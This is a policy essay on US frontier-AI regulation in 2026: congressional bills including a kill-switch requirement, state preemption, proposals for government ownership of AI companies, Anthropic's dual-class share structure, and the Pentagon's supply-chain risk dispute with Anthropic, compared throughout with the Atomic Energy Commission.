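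IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people with knowledge of the talks described the draft Senate AI bill as largely a response to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The draft would have given developers a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The government could have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, and they had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety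 tests.

Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that people involved thought the bipartisan bill was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it within a week. In September the Senate blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to install an emergency shutdown mechanism. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, still saw little movement towards federal standards by 19 November.

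### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027, in the November 2026 midterm elections. Bills that Congress has not passed by then expire, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs.

*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes the party's plans. Trahan's office says she will push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a law clarifying that companies can be responsible for harm their AI systems cause. Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, promises "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies, the closest proposal in the story to a new AEC.

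President Trump has said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers, which would take many Republican votes. Some Republicans might provide them. Nathaniel Moran of Texas has worked with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down and would allow federal officials to step in if a system was causing harm. But even Republicans who support such a bill would find it harder to vote to override a president of their own party.

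Democrats could also attach AI rules to one of the bills that Congress has to pass every year, suggests Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James. Mills thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

Democrats could also accept federal preemption of state AI laws, which the White House and many AI companies want, in exchange for federal duties on developers. In 1957 Senator Anderson won public hearings on reactors by attaching them to an insurance law that the nuclear industry badly needed. Preemption might serve the same purpose for AI, but Democrats would be giving up existing state laws for federal duties that a later Congress could weaken.

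Even without a new law, the majority will be able to compel some access to AI developers by calling their executives to testify under oath, although a hearing is a poor substitute for an inspection.

### Which delays come from private ownership

Private ownership has slowed these laws most clearly through lobbying. Anthropic's objections held up the Senate deal, and companies got changes to the California bills. A government laboratory can lobby too, as the Army did in Congress in 1945, but it cannot finance a campaign or threaten to move to another state.

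Companies have not all taken the same position, however. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and wanted more disclosure in the Senate bill. By September OpenAI was pressing Congress to act, publicly and in private, according to IAPP. The companies' influence is clearest in the content of the laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators may have copied industry practice because the companies knew most about what was workable, but the provisions dropped in California and New York were those that would have burdened developers most.

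Private owners also have rights that a government department does not. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that the Constitution protects its trade secrets as property and that the state cannot force it to speak. No contractor could have made the property argument about technical information on atomic energy while the AEC owned that information.

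Such claims can defeat a badly designed law, but legislators can still require disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticides, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that a company cannot claim the government took its data if it submitted the data to register a product, knowing how the government might use it. A law could offer AI companies similar terms. Legislators can also protect secrets by letting companies redact published reports while officials see the full versions, as Obernolte and Trahan did. A law also stays in effect during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it. Six months after xAI sued, the training-data law was still among those that the June draft would have displaced.

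The argument over preemption comes from federalism. It took up much of 2025 in Congress and was the main objection to the June draft. The same argument arose over privately owned nuclear power. When Minnesota tried to set stricter limits than the AEC on radioactive releases from a plant, a federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that federal law preempted the state's limits, and the Supreme Court agreed the next year. The federal nuclear rules were older than the state ones, whereas states regulated AI before Congress did. A federal AI law therefore has to take away protections that states have already passed and people campaigned for.

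Private ownership is also partly responsible for that, since California could not have regulated a federal AI program. But federalism has also sped up regulation. Without it, the only binding frontier AI rules in the United States would have been Biden's, which ended in January 2025.

Party politics explains much of the rest. It ended the reporting duty, and it is the main reason to doubt that the next Congress will pass a law. Governments dealing with the same few private companies made very different choices. The US federal government imposed a reporting duty and then revoked it, California passed a law, and Europe gave itself the power to withdraw a model. Private ownership may still explain why no American law yet includes a power to stop a dangerous release, although Congress came close enough in 2026 to draft one in detail.

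## Proposals for government ownership of AI

When Congress was deciding in 1946 how to run the atomic program, the government already owned it. The government could still acquire AI companies, or parts of them, and by 2026 politicians as different as President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist from Vermont, were suggesting that it should. Owning shares can give the government much less power than the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had, however, and under most of the proposals it would.

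### From a small stake to full nationalisation

On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Sanders had argued a few days earlier that the public should own half of the big AI companies. A month later, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 per cent of its shares to American sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds.

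Trump returned to the subject in an interview with TIME, published on 1 October. He ruled out nationalising the companies, but said of taking shares in them, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also mentioned the government's 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which he said had made about $60 billion. Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a government stake in Anthropic.

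The Intel stake is a poor model for oversight. When the government took it in 2025, it got no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Trump seems to see such stakes mainly as a way for the country to make money.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk reports that the commission listed the program first among its 32 recommendations and defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains.

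According to comments on the online discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), the commission wanted Congress to authorise multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It did not propose that the government own the resulting AI. The government could write safety conditions into such contracts, much as the AEC did with its contractors. But the program was meant to win a race with China, so officials would be under pressure to use their influence to speed the companies up.

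Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, proposes building on what remains of the original Manhattan Project. The Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's weapons work and laboratories, has 17 national laboratories and hires companies and universities to run them. By Poneman's count, some 14,000 federal officials supervise, "at least theoretically," more than 95,000 contractors. He suggests that AI companies use the laboratories' supercomputers and experts while keeping their own intellectual property. The Idaho laboratory, on the site the AEC chose in 1949, already helps competing reactor companies in this way, using separate teams of scientists to protect each company's secrets.

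Under Poneman's plan, the department would control what happened on its own machines, but a company could train its best models elsewhere. So he also wants Congress to pass a comprehensive law, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, on the deployment, use and export of AI.

The laboratories would struggle to compete with the companies unless they grew much larger. Poneman put the department's science budget at $8 billion a year in 2024. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic alone had commitments of about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, part of a total of roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

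In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should take over AI companies entirely. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. He also attacks a bill, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would step in when a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He takes this to mean that Anthropic would permit a model to kill up to 50. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms lawful.

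Ackerman's better argument is that people outside the AI companies cannot tell whether warnings from inside are sincere or a way of impressing investors. He cites an Anthropic researcher who sees a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. Nationalisation might not help, because governments can also hide information. The Soviet state owned Mayak and hid the explosion there for almost 32 years.

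The table puts the proposals roughly in order of the control they would give.

| Proposal | Supporter | What the government would own | What it would control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stake | Trump, and reportedly Altman | A few per cent of each company | Very little |
| Half of each company | Sanders | 50% of the shares | Depends on the votes attached to the shares |
| Public-private project | US-China commission | Not necessarily anything | Whatever the contracts specify |
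| Government laboratories run by contractors | Poneman | Laboratories and supercomputers | Work done there |
| Full nationalisation | Ackerman | The companies | Everything those companies do |

Congress has enacted none of these proposals. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies, although the Trump administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. The nearest thing to a public AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It uses the Energy Department's laboratories and supercomputers to apply AI to science, and private companies take part without giving up their models.

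### What a stake in Anthropic would buy

A company can sell shares to the public without selling control. Anthropic did this when it went public in November 2026, under a structure that Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) had set out the month before:

- Class A shares are the ones the public can buy. Each carries one vote, but all of them together have only 49.9 per cent of the general shareholder vote.
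- Class F is a single share with the other 50.1 per cent and no claim on profits. It belongs to a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders control.
- Class T is also a single share with no claim on profits. It lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the board.
- Class N shares have the same claim on profits as Class A but normally no vote. Amazon and Google hold this kind.
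- Class E shares give employees a vote on a few limited matters.

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, so the founders can fill those seats by themselves.

If the government acquired 5 per cent of Anthropic in Class N shares, as the company's big business partners did, it would have no vote. Zinner gives Amazon 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, both without general votes. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, lists another 6.5 per cent, also without votes, in a charitable fund that Anthropic set up. That leaves Class A with a little less than two-thirds of the stock. If the government's 5 per cent were in Class A shares instead, it would hold about 8 per cent of that class. Class A has 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so the government would have about 4 per cent of the general vote.

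Under Sanders's proposal for a 50 per cent stake, the government's share of the general vote would depend on where its shares came from. If it bought them all from existing Class A holders, it would have about 39 per cent. If Anthropic issued new Class A shares until the government owned half the company, its share would be about 30 per cent, because the old Class A shares would still have votes.

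| Government's holding | Share of the general vote | Directors it could elect alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the company, in Class N | None | None |
| 5% of the company, in Class A | About 4% | None |
| 50% of the company, in Class A | About 30–39% | None |
| Every Class A share | 49.9% | None |

Vonk cites a press estimate that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public. At that price, the government could spend $750 billion to buy half the company and still lose every general vote on which the founders opposed it.

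The founders could lose control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of them cannot agree, their votes follow the same proportions as those of the public's Class A shares. Their control ends once fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. A government with most of the Class A shares could then choose three directors, but the trust would still choose the other four. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, a power an outside shareholder would not have.

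The government could instead demand a special share of its own. In 2025 it obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. That share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI company could carry a veto over releases and might cost the government nothing. But the company would have to agree to it, or Congress would have to require it. If Congress were willing to require it, it could give a regulator the same veto over every developer without using shares.

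Even a majority shareholder in an AI company would have less control than the AEC had. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the agency title to all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. Anthropic's models belong to the company rather than its shareholders, and a stake in Anthropic gives no rights over OpenAI or future start-ups. Even if the government bought every leading developer, it would still need something like the 1946 ban on private plants to stop new developers from forming. It also could not recover models that developers had already released for anyone to download.

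Influence over a company does not always match share ownership. Amazon's 14.6 per cent stake in Anthropic carried no general voting rights, yet Amazon's warning to the Treasury secretary reportedly led to the June order that took two of Anthropic's models offline. Several of Anthropic's suppliers also own shares in it, and Zinner points out that their contracts, on matters such as financing and unpaid rent, give them rights that their shares do not.

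### Control through contracts and emergency powers

A government can use its buying power to influence a company it does not own. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department that ruled out using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

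Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to describe how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

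The department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement rules. Instead, it used a law that the government rarely invokes, as the law blog Notice & Comment observes. Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Justice Department later described the contractor ban more narrowly, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports.

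The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, set aside one designation. She called the government's record "slim" and, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026), found "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly.

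The appeals court's majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. Anthropic had said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had saboteurs in mind, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

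The designation the appeals court upheld is still in force. Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The government's supporters have a reasonable point about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its appeal that the ruling it is challenging exposes American companies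 to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Despite this pressure, the Defense Department did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic. The contract was small for a company that, according to Vonk, took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although the ban on contractors threatened much more business than that. The AEC had more leverage over General Electric in the 1940s, because the company could not refuse the agency's terms and lawfully own a plutonium plant itself. The Defense Department was also trying to remove limits on how it could use a model, while most people who want government control of AI hope it will add limits.

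Emergency powers can give the government more control than a contract. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the 2023 reporting duty, also lets presidents make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Congress has to renew this power periodically. The US-China commission wanted the Pentagon to give its AGI program a top priority rating under the same system. A president could probably use the power to claim scarce chips or computing time. It is less clear whether he could make a company train a new model or drop its terms of use. Congress wrote the law to speed up production, so it is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous release.

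A president cannot seize a company just because there is an emergency. In 1952 Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress. Even if Congress authorized the seizure of AI companies, the Constitution would require the government to pay their owners fair compensation, which could be about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic alone. Congress had few owners to compensate when it legislated on nuclear development in 1946, because the government already held nearly everything in the field.

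### Objections to public ownership

Adam Thierer makes the free-market case against every version of these proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. In his view, both rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets, which discover what works by letting many firms try different things. He argues that officials in charge of AI systems would have to decide which firms to support and which technical ideas to develop. He would rather address concerns about AI through taxes or regulations that apply generally.

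Thierer's argument is strong against a single national AI laboratory, which could shut out rival designs as the AEC's monopoly did, but much weaker against a 5 per cent stake without votes, which would give officials no say in technical choices. A government that owned part of OpenAI and none of its competitors might still be tempted to favour OpenAI. Altman's reported plan reduces that risk by including all the leading companies, but the government would still have a financial interest in protecting them from newcomers.

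Nationalisation could also drive away the people who build the models. When Anthropic filed to go public, its co-founders each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. They have promised to give most of this wealth away, but no government salary comes close to what successful AI companies can offer. Researchers could leave for a foreign competitor. Szilard and Anderson had a similar worry about atomic research in 1945.

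Having a contractor run the laboratory would partly solve the pay problem, because a university or company can pay more than the civil service does. But the contractor could not easily match shares in a company worth over a trillion dollars. Some researchers dislike the commercial race and might prefer a public laboratory. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". It is hard to know how many others would move for that reason.

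A government that owns shares in AI companies would profit from the industry it regulates. A 5 per cent stake in Anthropic would have been worth about $75 billion at the company's estimated value in November. If an order to withdraw a model cut the share price by a tenth, the government would lose $7.5 billion on paper. State owners have often judged their own nuclear plants leniently, and the prospect of such a loss would give AI regulators a similar reason to hesitate before ordering a withdrawal.

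Supporters of a public stake can reply that the government already gains from AI profits through taxes, and that a separate, non-voting fund could hold the shares. Separation would help, especially if regulators had no role in managing the fund. But the president would still have influence over both the regulators and the fund, and Trump has shown that he closely watches the value of the Intel stake.

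The public can also share in the gains without the government owning anything. In October Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a charitable fund with 5 per cent of the company's shares. The board could add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The fund avoids giving regulators a financial interest in the company. However, when Anthropic announced it, the company did not disclose who would oversee the fund or receive the money, and a company's charity is not accountable to voters.

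The most serious objection to public ownership is that it could give one government too much power. If the government had owned Claude in February 2026, Hegseth could have ordered the change he wanted on autonomous weapons and surveillance instead of negotiating for it, and no company could have refused or taken him to court.

Private ownership concentrates power too. Vonk notes that Anthropic's seven founders and five trustees decide what happens to a system that millions of people rely on for their work, and that government oversight is the main outside check left. Voters, who can remove a president, cannot remove the founders. However, nationalisation without any limits on the president would replace one small group with another.

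Congress limited the president's control of the AEC by protecting its commissioners from dismissal without cause and by setting up the Joint Committee. After the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on federal agencies, Congress probably could not give the heads of a new AI agency the same protection. It could still create a joint committee with the power to demand documents, and write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into the law creating the agency.
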